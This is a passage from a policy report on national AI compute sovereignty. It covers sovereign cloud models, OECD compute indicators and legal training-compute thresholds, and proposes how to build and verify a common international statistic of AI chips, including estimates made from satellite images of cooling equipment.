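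In practice, B and C are often the same country. Abu Dhabi's "Sovereign AI Cloud", a $3.54 billion project of the emirate's government, is located in the United Arab Emirates and mainly serves local public bodies and regulated industries. Oracle provides the cloud, which runs on more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. The United Arab Emirates is therefore A and D, and the United States is B and C.

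Gaining one kind of control can also weaken another. The November rule favours American-owned data centres in Malaysia over local ones, so a Malaysian government that insisted on domestic operators would have more control over who runs its data centres but less certainty of getting chips for them.

### Does spending on sovereignty buy control?

The description of the Abu Dhabi project comes from *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of 185 government-backed projects that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) last updated in August 2026. Infrastructure such as data centres and supercomputers makes up 59% of the projects. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so about half have a known American partner. Nvidia supplies GPUs for 45% of the infrastructure projects. CNAS concludes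 that building a national data centre to escape American cloud companies "only shifts exposure" to another layer of American technology.

A project without a foreign partner can still depend on foreign hardware. A.X K1, a Korean language model with 519 billion parameters, has only Korean partners in the index, but its developers trained it on up to 1,536 Nvidia H200s. The share of projects in the index with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August, which is some evidence of more independence but doesn't rule out dependence on foreign hardware.

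The Korean case also shows why moving a dependence from one layer to another can be worthwhile. SK Telecom, which led the project, procured the GPUs itself rather than renting them from an American cloud company. CNAS is right that the dependence remains, but it overlooks that a cloud company can shut off GPUs already in use, while a chip supplier can refuse the next order.

*The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford survey of what companies sell under this label, also finds that the products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence. But it distinguishes three kinds of sovereign cloud that differ a good deal in the protection they give.

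In the weakest arrangement, an American company keeps running the cloud and adds technical controls. Microsoft, for example, lets customers hold their encryption keys outside its cloud so that it cannot read their stored data. Microsoft and Amazon also promise to contest in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, which implies that American law can reach those services. Encryption would not keep the chips running if such an order took effect. These controls may be adequate for a government that wants to protect citizens' records, but not for one that fears losing its compute.

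In another arrangement, a local company runs the cloud with American technology. The French defence company Thales controls S3NS, which uses Google's technology, and Bleu, a joint venture of French companies, uses Microsoft's. Because the operator is French, an American court has much less power to demand its data. Staff who live in the EU run Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud separately from the company's other systems, but Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries, so it gives less legal protection against such demands.

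Clouds that run on the customer's premises with no connection to the supplier's network offer the strongest protection. Their main customers are armed forces and intelligence agencies. These systems should keep working if the supplier tries to shut them off, though Meinhardt and colleagues cite doubts about how isolated some of them are.

Vili Lehdonvirta, who worked on both censuses, questions in Aalto University's *Cloud empires* whether a country that buys its sovereignty as a service really has it. He also asks what would happen to the data if the supplier stopped providing the extra service. Suppliers do change their plans. OpenAI, for example, shelved Stargate UK, its British data centre project, on its own initiative. A programme that fails to make a country independent can still be useful. Meinhardt and colleagues find that many of these projects give local developers their first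 real access to GPUs, after years as low-priority customers.

Domestic operators also pose risks, since a country can control its compute while its citizens lack control over their data. *The Impact of the Russia-Ukraine Conflict on the Cloud Computing Risk Landscape* (2025) warns that, without independent oversight, a state could use a sovereign cloud for surveillance or leave customers locked in to a provider under its influence.

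### Is full control worth its price?

No country fully controls the compute it uses at every level. Even the United States relies on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines for its chips. The practical dispute is over how much a government should pay for more control, which Europe is now debating. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act sets four levels of sovereignty, and more sensitive work faces stricter requirements for European ownership and location. Huynh says the main requirement for ordinary work is to keep data in Europe, so American companies can continue to supply most of the market.

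Before the proposal, France and the heads of 25 European cloud companies had asked for more than it included. They wanted tests of ownership and "effective control", and a share of public contracts reserved for European providers, according to ICLE's *AI and the European Union's Digital-Sovereignty Trap* (2026). The cloud companies would profit from such a rule, but others have reasons to support it too. Anyone who fears that Washington will restrict cloud access as it has restricted chips has a reason to care who runs the data centre, and so does anyone who worries that US authorities could obtain their data under the CLOUD Act.

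ICLE, a research centre for law and economics, opposes excluding providers by nationality. It argues that the gap between the best AI systems and the alternatives is widening, and that the only complete supply of frontier compute open to Europe is American-led. It says Europe should instead speed up permits, expand the grid and direct demand towards capable providers located in the EU. Faster permits and a larger grid would also help European providers, so a government could follow that part of the advice and still reserve its most sensitive work for them.

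Techgoondu's *With global uncertainty, AI sovereignty bubbles up as a priority in Asia-Pacific* (2026) reports a forecast that AI adoption could reach 43.8% by 2035 if governments work with commercial providers under strict assurances, as Singapore does, but only 9.6% if they require a fully domestic supply. These figures are too precise for a forecast nine years ahead, but it is plausible that requiring a fully domestic supply would lower adoption, because that supply would include chips that almost no country can make. The forecast is much weaker evidence about less demanding goals, such as a domestic operator using imported chips.

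The size of the local market also matters. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) finds that local data centres can bring growth, jobs and digital sovereignty, but only with affordable energy and plenty of local demand. It also finds that they can strain the grid and push up land prices. A small country might pay for chips that sit idle while its companies rent better ones abroad.

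Countries can instead accept dependence and manage it. Brookings (2026) calls this "managed interdependence" and recommends that governments list what they depend on at each layer, use several suppliers and insist on standards that make it easy to switch. Britain already accepts a good deal of dependence. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Behind AI, a massive infrastructure is changing geopolitics* notes that British intelligence agencies reportedly keep secrets on Amazon's platform. Most large suppliers are American, so a country that uses several may still depend on the United States. Malaysia avoids this problem by using both American and Chinese clouds, but doing so exposes its data to the laws of both countries.

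Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues for a middle course, in which countries own a deliberately small amount of compute, preferably pooled with other countries. It argues that a government's rules for foreign suppliers have little force if it can't manage without them. With its own compute as a fallback, the government can enforce those rules and, if necessary, stop using the suppliers.

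The Korean model gives an idea of what a fallback might cost. SK Telecom trained it in about 73 days on at most 1,536 H200s. At the prices in the first section, about $25,000 per chip and 38% more for complete servers, that many chips would cost roughly $53 million, before the building, power and staff. The same hardware could not serve a whole population or match the frontier, and its owner would still have to buy the next generation from Nvidia. But the hardware could keep a government's most important systems running while the country looked for another supplier.

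## What have governments done to measure compute together?

To decide how much compute it should own, a government needs to know how much it has and how that compares with other countries. Most joint work on measuring compute has taken place at the OECD, whose expert group on AI compute began meeting in April 2021. By 2023 the group's three chairs came from Anthropic, the British government and Nvidia, which makes most AI chips.

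### The OECD's blueprint

The group found no standard definition of AI compute, so it proposed one in the OECD's 2023 blueprint. The blueprint defines AI compute as "one or more stacks of hardware and software" that efficiently support specialised AI work. A stack consists of layers that have to work together, such as processors, memory, storage, networking and programs. The definition covers both a hyperscaler's data centre and a laptop or phone that runs a small model.

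The blueprint's definition describes AI compute reasonably well but is a poor basis for counting it. Software has no natural unit, and the blueprint sets no minimum size or test of efficiency, so a statistician could not tell whether to include a gaming computer. The OECD acknowledged that nobody had defined a common unit for the whole stack.

Many machines that run AI also do other work. The blueprint cites a study in which machine learning took less than 15% of Google's energy use from 2019 to 2021. It also cites an unnamed cloud company's estimate that business customers spent 7 to 10% of their computing budgets on AI. About 40% of that AI spending went on ordinary processors rather than accelerators, so a count of accelerators alone would have missed much of the computing that companies did for AI. These figures predate the boom after ChatGPT, and AI's share must be much higher now.

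The blueprint leaves each government to decide what counts as domestic, including whether to count a data centre on its territory that a foreign company owns, or compute that it uses in another country. Two governments could therefore follow the blueprint and both count the same site.

The OECD used the TOP500 list of supercomputers to show how much the choice of measure matters. In November 2022 China had 32% of the machines on the list and the United States had 25%. By total performance, the United States had 44%, Japan 13% and China 11%. Japan had only 6% of the machines, but they were much faster on average. Even the performance totals can mislead, because a single job can't run across several supercomputers, so ten small machines are not equivalent to one machine with the same combined speed.

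The blueprint recommends that governments plan their compute along three dimensions:

- Capacity is how much compute is available and how much of it people use.
- Effectiveness is whether the country can make good use of it, which depends on skills, policy, innovation and access.
- Resilience covers security, sovereignty and environmental sustainability.

How much compute a country needs depends on what it wants to do. A government that wants to train very large models needs a few big systems, which the OECD calls "scaling up". One that wants to spread AI through its economy may do better with many small systems, which the OECD calls "scaling out". Thailand and Indonesia, for example, have supported small clusters at several universities. A ranking by total compute would not show this difference.

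According to the OECD, in 2023 no country had enough data on its AI compute or a specific plan for it. Users often lacked data too. Of the 118 people who completed the expert group's survey, 27% said they measured their AI compute, and another 22% used some metrics irregularly. The sample was small and the respondents already knew the subject, so the share of all organisations measuring their AI compute was probably lower.

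### Counting cloud regions

The OECD then worked with the Oxford researchers behind the map of the Compute North and Compute South to find something countries could measure. They chose the public cloud, meaning computing power any customer can rent on demand. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* explains that small companies, universities and public agencies can use it. Cloud companies also publish what they offer and where, but public data on private clusters and government machines is often lacking.

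In October 2025, the OECD published *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, in which Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues set out a method for counting the cloud regions in each country that can support AI. A researcher first chooses cloud companies that together have most of the market and lists all their cloud regions on a given date. The researcher then matches each region to a country and checks the companies' websites and ordering pages to see which accelerators customers can rent there. A region counts as able to support both the development and deployment of AI if it offers a chip suited to training, and deployment alone if it offers only weaker chips. Finally, the researcher adds up the regions in each country.

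The pilot used the same census of October 2023 as the map. It covered six companies and found 187 regions in 39 economies, with these results for the OECD's 38 members:

| Best public cloud compute in the country | OECD members |
|---|---|
| Suitable for training and deployment | 13 |
| Suitable for deployment only | 4 |
| None | 21 |

Belgium, Finland, Norway, Poland and Spain were among the 21. All five had cloud regions, but customers couldn't rent the GPUs in the census from any of them. Lehdonvirta and colleagues' 2024 country table lists 101 cloud regions in OECD members. Only 52 of these offered GPUs, and 22 of those were in the United States.

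The census checked for five Nvidia chips, including the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had made for China. The researchers did not find either of these two for rent anywhere, even in China. Yet Chinese companies had bought such chips, since DeepSeek trained a model on H800s. A census of the public cloud can therefore miss the hardware that matters most to a country's leading developers.

It also does not measure how much compute each country has. Israel had one cloud region, which offered A100s, yet it was in the same top category as the United States, which had 18 regions with A100s and eight with the newer H100. Lehdonvirta and colleagues asked experts, including three from hyperscalers, how many GPUs each region had, and none would or could give a figure. But the experts agreed that an American region probably had more of any given chip than a region elsewhere. If so, the gap between the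 United States and other countries was larger than the number of regions suggested.

### Four tiers of chips

In the pilot, people looked up each region by hand. The OECD has since automated the work with software that queries the cloud companies' systems and updates the data regularly. The automated indicator covers seven companies. It adds Baidu and the European provider Exoscale to the pilot's list but leaves out Huawei, which the OECD plans to include later along with Oracle and CoreWeave.

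The indicator counts availability zones. A region has one or more zones, and each zone may contain several data centres. The OECD sorts the chips into four tiers by what they can be used for, including fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts a finished model with a modest amount of extra training.

| Tier | Suitable for | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training, fine-tuning and inference | A100, H100, B300, MI300X, Trainium2, TPU v7 |
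| 2 | Fine-tuning and inference | V100, A10, L4 |
| 3 | Inference | T4, Inferentia2 |
| 4 | No AI work | Tesla P4, Tesla P100 |

The OECD assigns each zone the tier of its best chip and puts zones without GPUs in a fifth category. It then publishes each country's share of zones in each tier.

This rule can rank countries in the wrong order. Suppose one country has a single zone containing one server with eight A100s, and another has ten zones, four with 100,000 H100s each and six with no GPUs. The first country has 100% of its zones in Tier 1 and the second has 40%, although the second has about 170,000 times as much computing power. A country can also lower its percentage by opening a data centre for ordinary computing. The number of Tier 1 zones puts these two countries in the right order, but the ratio between them is only four to one.

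Tier 1 is also very broad. It includes both the A100 and Google's TPU v7, which has more than seven times the A100's computing power by the H100-equivalents in the first section. The results can't be compared with the pilot's because the OECD changed the unit from regions to zones and moved the V100 from "deployment only" to a tier that includes fine-tuning.

In April 2026 the published list still put Google's TPU v3 in both Tier 1 and Tier 2. The error matters only for a zone where the TPU v3 is the best chip available, because any other Tier 1 chip would put the zone in Tier 1 anyway. It probably affects few results, but a user can't tell which tier the software applied.

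The OECD says its data show whether compute is available, not how much there is, and it hopes to add estimates of energy use and data centre capacity. The indicator therefore cannot show which country has more compute, and it omits private clusters such as Colossus 1. It is still useful for finding out whether a company or university can rent a suitable chip in its own country, under that country's laws. It is easy to update, and anyone can check it against the cloud companies' lists.

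The OECD also said the cloud data could feed into its AI Index, a broader measure of national AI capabilities that the OECD (2026) introduced in February. If the Index rewards countries for having Tier 1 zones, a government could improve its score by persuading a cloud company to install one server. In September 2026, more than five years after the expert group first met, the OECD's *AI Compute* page still described its task as helping governments establish a basic framework for measurement.

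### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators have come closer to a common unit than statisticians have. Several laws on AI models count the operations that a developer uses in training, because this gives regulators a rough way to identify the most capable models before anyone has tested them. The main thresholds, with two American limits on hardware for comparison, are:

| Rule | What it counts | Threshold |
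|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | FLOP used to train a model | 10^25 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Operations used to train and modify a model | 10^26 |
| US executive order (2023, revoked 2025) | Operations used to train a model | 10^26 |
| The same order | Peak operations per second of a cluster | 10^20 |
| US remote-access rule (2026) | TPP of the chips serving restricted customers | 12 million |

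The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than the threshold implies, and the Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold.

The total is cumulative. It includes the main training run, fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data, which is training material that another model has generated. In guidelines of July 2025 the Commission described two ways to estimate it, and said that it would accept any method that the developer judged accurate to within 30%. One is the hardware calculation in the first section. The other uses the size of the model and of its training data:

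training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by a value and adds the result to a running total, which takes two FLOP per parameter. The computer then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter. This takes about twice as much arithmetic, bringing the total to about six FLOP per parameter for each token. The formula ignores some smaller calculations, such as comparing each token with the others in a passage.

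Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, makes a good example because the company published the necessary figures. The largest version has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta also reported 30.84 million hours of H100 time, which is 1.11 × 10^11 seconds, and utilisation of around 40%. At the H100's 16-bit speed, the hardware calculation gives:

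(1.11 × 10^11 s) × (9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The second estimate is 16% higher, within the Commission's margin. Both estimates are well above the European threshold and well below California's.

Counting the wrong parameters can cause a much larger error. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the parameters in use, which is a third of the European threshold. Counting all the parameters gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP, or six times the threshold. The lower figure is correct because parameters that the model skips require no arithmetic. Similarly, using the H100's 8-bit speed for Llama's 16-bit training would double the hardware estimate.

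California's law, signed in September 2025, counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones. It includes later fine-tuning and other material changes to a model, but does not mention compute used to generate synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for training and another 3 × 10^25 to generate the training data. The total exceeds 10^26 only if the synthetic data counts, so a regulator using the European method would place the model above that level, while one reading California's definition narrowly would not.

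These laws do not measure how much compute a country has. They count the total compute used to train a model, even if the developer rented chips in several countries. They also exclude the compute used to run the model for its users.

The American executive order of 2023 came closest to an official count of hardware. Besides the developers of large models, it covered anyone who owned or acquired a large computing cluster, who had to tell the government where the cluster was and how much computing power it had. The rule applied to clusters in one data centre with fast internal links and a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second. The order did not specify a numerical precision, so the threshold could mean about 50,500 H100s at 8 bits or 101,000 at 16 bits.

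In September 2024 the Commerce Department's export bureau proposed collecting quarterly reports on large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order behind the proposal on 20 January 2025, before the rule became final. The reports would have left out smaller clusters, and the government might have kept the reports secret. But they would have covered the largest sites in the country that has most of the world's AI compute.

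The American remote-access rule of November 2026 measures hardware in another way. A cluster at its threshold has about 758 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that cluster would need more than six months to train a model that reached the EU's threshold, and more than five years to train one that reached California's. The rules serve different purposes, so their limits need not match, but a company that rents chips in one country to train a model for sale in another may have to keep three counts of the same work.

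### The UN panel's figures

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had to use non-government sources for national compute figures in its *Preliminary Report* (2026). The General Assembly created the panel in 2025 to give every country a shared body of evidence. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The United Nations (2026) described their July report as the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI.

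The panel reported that 75% of the computing power of the "500 largest-known" AI clusters was in the United States, 15% in China and 10% elsewhere. It cited *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the study behind Epoch AI's cluster count. The shares were more than a year old when the panel published them, and they covered a small part of the world's capacity.

The figures became less precise as people repeated them. The body of the panel's report refers to the largest *known* clusters, but its executive summary omits that word and refers to the world's top 500. An article about the report in The Next Web (2026) went further and said the two countries had about 90% of the compute that trains the most capable systems. The original study did not measure that, because it counted clusters that could train large models, whatever their owners used them for.

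The panel was right to use the study, because no official source could have replaced it. The OECD's indicator has no quantities. China publishes a national total but doesn't state the numerical precision used or the hardware covered, and the United States publishes no total. The panel cites the OECD's AI Index on what makes up national AI capacity, but had to rely on private researchers for the amounts. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, also cites outside academic research on compute, including the 2025 census of compute sovereignty.

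Private figures have some advantages over official ones. Epoch AI publishes its methods and ranges of uncertainty, and it has no national total to exaggerate or hide. Unlike a government, however, it cannot require companies to answer its questions. Lehdonvirta and colleagues noted that by 2024 Norway had made data centre operators register and provide basic details of their capabilities and workloads. The UN panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027. Unless more governments collect and publish such data by then, the panel will probably have to use private estimates again.

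## What would a common measure of compute contain?

Governments already pool figures on oil, grain and bank lending through three international systems, although many would rather keep some of those figures secret. None of these systems covers chips, so any lesson for compute is an inference, but they show how a shared statistic can work when some countries report late, in part or not at all.

### How oil, grain and bank statistics handle secrecy

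The Joint Organisations Data Initiative (JODI) gathers monthly figures on oil production, trade, stocks and demand from about a hundred countries. Six organisations, including OPEC and the International Energy Agency, started it in 2001 because oil-producing and oil-consuming countries thought poor data made prices less stable. JODI asks governments for national totals, so companies do not have to show their figures to other countries. It cannot force anyone to report, but if a government sends nothing, the published table shows the gap. JODI has also rated countries, with smiley faces, on how promptly, fully and regularly they report.

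The G20 set up the Agricultural Market Information System (AMIS) in 2011, after two sharp rises in food prices. It covers wheat, maize, rice and soybeans. Its hardest problem is the lack of data from China, which holds around half of the world's wheat stocks by American estimates but does not regularly publish the size of its state reserves. AMIS publishes its world totals both with and without China, so readers can see how much the totals depend on the uncertain Chinese figure. It also publishes the UN food agency's estimates beside those of the US Department of Agriculture and the International Grains Council. A sister project monitors crops by satellite.

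The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, has the most elaborate system. Commercial banks report to their central bank, which adds up the figures and sends the totals to the BIS every quarter. A central bank can mark a figure as confidential, and the BIS publishes it only as part of a larger total. A country that reports nothing still appears in the data as a borrower, because banks elsewhere report what they have lent there.

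It also counts the same lending in two ways. Suppose a Japanese bank in Tokyo lends $100 million to its London branch, which lends the money to a company in Brazil. The locational statistics go by where each office is, so they record a $100 million claim by Japan on Britain and another by Britain on Brazil. The consolidated statistics go by the parent bank's nationality, so they leave out the loan within the bank and record only a $100 million claim by Japan on Brazil. The locational statistics show where money crosses borders, and the consolidated statistics show which country's bank would lose money if the Brazilian company failed.

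### The unit

The most useful data to collect is a count of chips by model. A statistician can convert these counts into H100-equivalents or any other unit, and redo the conversion if a better unit comes along. If governments sent only a total in H100-equivalents, nobody could later work out how much memory the chips had or how well they suited inference.

A list of chip models would also let competitors see what a company has bought, and a Chinese data centre would have to name any restricted Nvidia chips it had. Some operators would report a total but refuse to give a list. One compromise is to give the list to the national statistics office and share only the total with other countries.

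If a government sends a total, it has to state the numerical precision. Japan's public supercomputer ABCI 3.0 is a good example. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) lists it with 6,128 Nvidia H200s and a peak of 6.22 exaflop/s at 16 bits. Anyone can check that peak against the chip count, because 6,128 chips at 0.99 petaflop/s each give 6.07 exaflop/s, within 3% of the stated figure.

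A Chinese announcement from August 2026 is much harder to use. China Daily's *World's largest AI computing facility completed in Inner Mongolia* (2026) reports that a campus built by the energy company Envision is designed for one million petaflop/s, without giving the numerical precision. That is about a million H100-equivalents if the figure is for 16-bit operations, but about 505,000 if it is for 8-bit operations.

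Dense 8-bit speed is the natural choice for the published totals because Epoch AI's existing series use it. Governments that dislike a unit named after an American product could publish the same quantity in exaflop/s, counting every thousand H100s as 1.979 exaflop/s.

### The smallest facility counted

A high threshold keeps the work manageable but leaves out a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of large data centres estimates that the database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI compute in December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. Some of the rest is in large sites that nobody has found, but Epoch AI thinks sites under 100 megawatts could also add up to a significant amount. A low threshold would include these sites but create paperwork for many small operators. Countries could instead ask each company for a full record of each large site and a single yearly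 total for its smaller ones.

Any threshold needs a definition of a site. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has three AI buildings in operation. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), they added roughly 19,000, 22,000 and 40,000 H100-equivalents as each came into use. A threshold of 50,000 would cover the campus as a whole but none of the buildings individually. An operator could avoid being counted by registering each building as a separate facility, unless the rules treat neighbouring buildings with the same owner as one site.

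A common measure should also specify numerical precision. Horinger's chips can do 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second at 8 bits but only about 0.8 × 10^20 at 16 bits, so whether they exceed the 10^20 threshold in the American executive order of 2023 depends on the precision used.

A threshold could also rise with the industry, like the cutoff of 1% of the leading machine in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. That cutoff was about 2,000 H100s in March 2025 but would be over 11,000 now that the largest site has more than a million H100-equivalents. A new site with 5,000 H100s would have counted last year but not this year. A fixed threshold makes years easier to compare, though the number of sites above it keeps growing.

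Prabhakar and colleagues recommend keeping public supercomputers, private clusters and cloud regions apart, because different people have access to each. A researcher may be able to apply for time on a public machine but cannot use a private cluster. A field for the type of facility would preserve this distinction without requiring three separate statistics.

### Installed or usable capacity

The Envision campus, which can hold up to a million accelerators, also shows the difference between a finished building and working chips. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910Cs and 600,000 Ascend 910Bs by the end of March 2026. Filling the campus would take two-thirds of those chips. If its full design capacity were counted as installed, it would equal 46% of the national total that China's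 industry ministry gave for the end of June.

A shared statistic could count the capacity a site was designed for, the chips installed in it, the chips that are switched on, or the work those chips do. Design capacity is easy to find in press releases but often wrong. Work done most closely reflects what a country gets from its compute, but it changes from hour to hour, and companies guard it because it shows how much business they have. Chips that are installed and connected to power are a reasonable compromise, because an inspector can count them and the number changes only when someone adds or removes hardware.

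Counting installed chips would overstate the compute some countries can use. Two countries with 100,000 H100s each would have the same total even if one kept them busy 80% of the time and the other 20%. Governments could also collect data on average utilisation and publish only the national figure.

### Location or ownership

Judging by the banking statistics, countries can count compute by both location and ownership. If each record lists the country where the chips are located and the home country of the company that owns them, statisticians can calculate either total. Mixing the two methods in one total would count some chips twice, as the earlier example of a data centre with ties to four countries showed.

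Ownership may need more than one field. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a site in Inner Mongolia with about 108,000 H100-equivalents. The data centre company VNET runs it, Huawei designed the chips, and ByteDance possibly owns and uses them. All three are Chinese, so the national totals are the same whichever company counts as the owner. If the operator were Singaporean, the totals would depend on that choice.

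A count of compute by user is the most informative for export policy and the hardest to produce. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling, for instance, covers only chips physically moved into China, so it leaves out the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Use is also very hard for outsiders to estimate. Epoch AI can say only that Google DeepMind was using between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, because Google does not reveal how it divides its chips among its AI laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products.

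Cloud companies know who pays them, so they could report the capacity they rent out by the customer's home country, as banks report loans by the borrower's country. Even if a country refused to take part, the data would then include the capacity its customers rent from these companies. A company that rents chips and re-lets them would need special treatment, or the same chips would be counted twice.

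### How often to report

The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At that rate, a six-month-old figure is 42% too low, so an annual statistic published half a year late would mislead most of its readers. Horinger had about 19,000 H100-equivalents in early March 2026, 41,000 by mid-May and 81,000 by mid-August. A count at the end of 2025 would have missed more than three-quarters of the compute running there in mid-August.

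A quarterly count of compute would lose little detail. Oil statisticians want monthly data because stocks and demand change every month, but data centres open one building at a time and chip makers publish their sales quarterly. A quarterly count would also match the banking statistics, which need several months of checking before publication. If the figures were published faster, competitors would learn more about each other's expansion.

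### What to keep confidential

Statistics offices usually withhold a total if readers could work out one company's figure from it. Suppose a country has two operators, with 60,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents. If the government publishes the total of 70,000, the smaller operator can subtract its own share and learn what its competitor has. In many countries outside the United States and China, one or two sites hold most of the compute, so the usual rule would block publication.

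If a national figure would reveal one company's compute, governments could publish a range, such as 50,000 to 100,000, delay publication by a year, or include the figure only in a regional total. They could also accept the disclosure. Saudi Arabia reports its oil production to JODI although nearly all of it comes from one company, Aramco.

Military and intelligence sites are harder to include. If every government leaves them out, the totals are comparable but too low by an unknown amount. If each government includes them in its total without listing them, the totals are more complete, but nobody else can check them. Site addresses are also sensitive, because they are as useful to an attacker as to an inspector. Whether governments should disclose even the totals is a separate question.

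### A record for one facility

The table shows how a record for Horinger might have looked on 30 September 2026. The entries are Epoch AI's estimates, but a real record would use Huawei's own figures. The last column shows one possible choice of which entries would be public and which only the statisticians would see.

| Field | Entry | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Statisticians |
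| Type | Private cluster | Statisticians |
| Country where it stands | China | Public, in the total by location |
| Chip owner and home country | Huawei, China | Public, in the total by ownership |
| Users by home country | Not publicly known | Statisticians |
| Chips in operation | About 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B | Statisticians |
| Peak speed, 8-bit, dense | 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second (81,000 H100-equivalents) | Public, in both totals |
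| Power for computing equipment | 170 MW | Statisticians |
| Finished but not yet running | One building, about 46 MW | Statisticians |
| Average utilisation | Not publicly known | Public, as a national average |
| Source and reliability | Satellite estimate, 90% interval 36,000 to 141,000 | Public, as a grade |

Only Huawei could supply the two unknown entries. The last row is modeled on JODI and AMIS, which show readers how far to trust each figure.

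### Checking the totals

A government might understate its compute to hide chips it was not supposed to have, or overstate it to attract investors. Existing laws offer little protection against either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that European, American and British rules have all relied on companies' own figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

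The easiest check is whether a country's figures add up. Grain statisticians compare a country's stocks with its harvest, trade and consumption, and the same method should work for chips. Suppose a country starts the year with 100,000 H100-equivalents, imports 70,000, exports 5,000 and retires 5,000. It should finish with 160,000. If it reports 130,000, the gap of 30,000 needs an explanation.

Unlike declarations of grain, declarations of compute could also be checked against total sales, because so few companies make the chips. By the end of 2025 the largest designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. If reporting countries together declared 17 million, the other 3 million would have to be in transit, retired, undeclared, or in countries that did not report. That 3 million would be a rough upper limit on what any non-reporting country held, provided that the companies, including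 Huawei, reported their sales honestly.

### Estimating compute from cooling equipment

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outdoors or on the roof, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI has measured the relationship between the size of this equipment and its cooling capacity, using the specifications of hundreds of products. An analyst identifies the type of cooler in the image, counts the units and fans, and measures the fans. The next step is:

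power for computing equipment = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. A Google site in Omaha provides a test of the model's cooling capacity estimates. The site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, from which the model estimates 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the site gives a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which corresponds to a cooling capacity of about 212 megawatts.

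At Horinger, Cottier and Bye began with three groups of almost identical three-storey buildings. They left out one group because it had few cooling towers and so probably held no powerful AI chips. Four finished buildings remained, with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed water vapour over at least one cooling tower. In others, the fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear because a satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment and the blades move in between. Three of the four buildings, accounting for about 225 of the 286 megawatts, showed such signs. According to reports, only about 76% of the racks in the Horinger area contain equipment, which lowers the estimate to 170 megawatts.

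No satellite can see which chips are inside. Cottier and Bye inferred them from Huawei's sales, assuming that chips take four months to go from sale to operation. This gave mostly Ascend 910Cs, which Huawei's disclosures put at about 0.76 of an H100 each, and some older 910Bs. The figures imply that each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of servers and networking, and equals 0.72 of an H100 on average:

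170,000 kW ÷ 1.5 kW per chip ≈ 113,000 chips

113,000 chips × 0.72 ≈ 81,000 H100-equivalents

The 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000. If Huawei declared 300,000 or 10,000 for the site, the images would be good reason to doubt it, but no one could use them to tell a true report of 80,000 from a false one of 60,000.

The estimate depends heavily on the steps that do not come from the images. The 76% is an average for the whole area. If every rack on Huawei's campus were full, the total would be about 107,000. The type of chip matters even more. Nvidia's B200 supplies 2.5 H100-equivalents and draws about 1 kilowatt by itself, or 1.74 kilowatts with supporting equipment under Epoch AI's usual allowance. The same 170 megawatts would therefore power B200s providing about 240,000 H100-equivalents, three times the estimate and well outside the interval. No evidence suggests that Huawei filled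 its own flagship site with Nvidia chips, but the images could not rule out B200s at another company's data centre.

The cooling model has done well in tests. Where Epoch AI had another estimate to compare, the model's figure was between 77% and 118% of it, although Epoch AI had used some of those cases to adjust the model. Epoch AI thinks that four in five of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. But some errors have been large. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook one kind of cooler for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The model doesn't work at all on Amazon's standard buildings, because they can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious fans outside.

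Researchers disagree about how useful satellite images are. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* cites Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in 2024 that the number, type and power use of chips are hard to determine from a photograph. The Federation accepts that satellite images don't show chips but argues that they are good for checking construction. It compared images of sites in Memphis and in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, with the companies' announcements and found inconsistencies at both.

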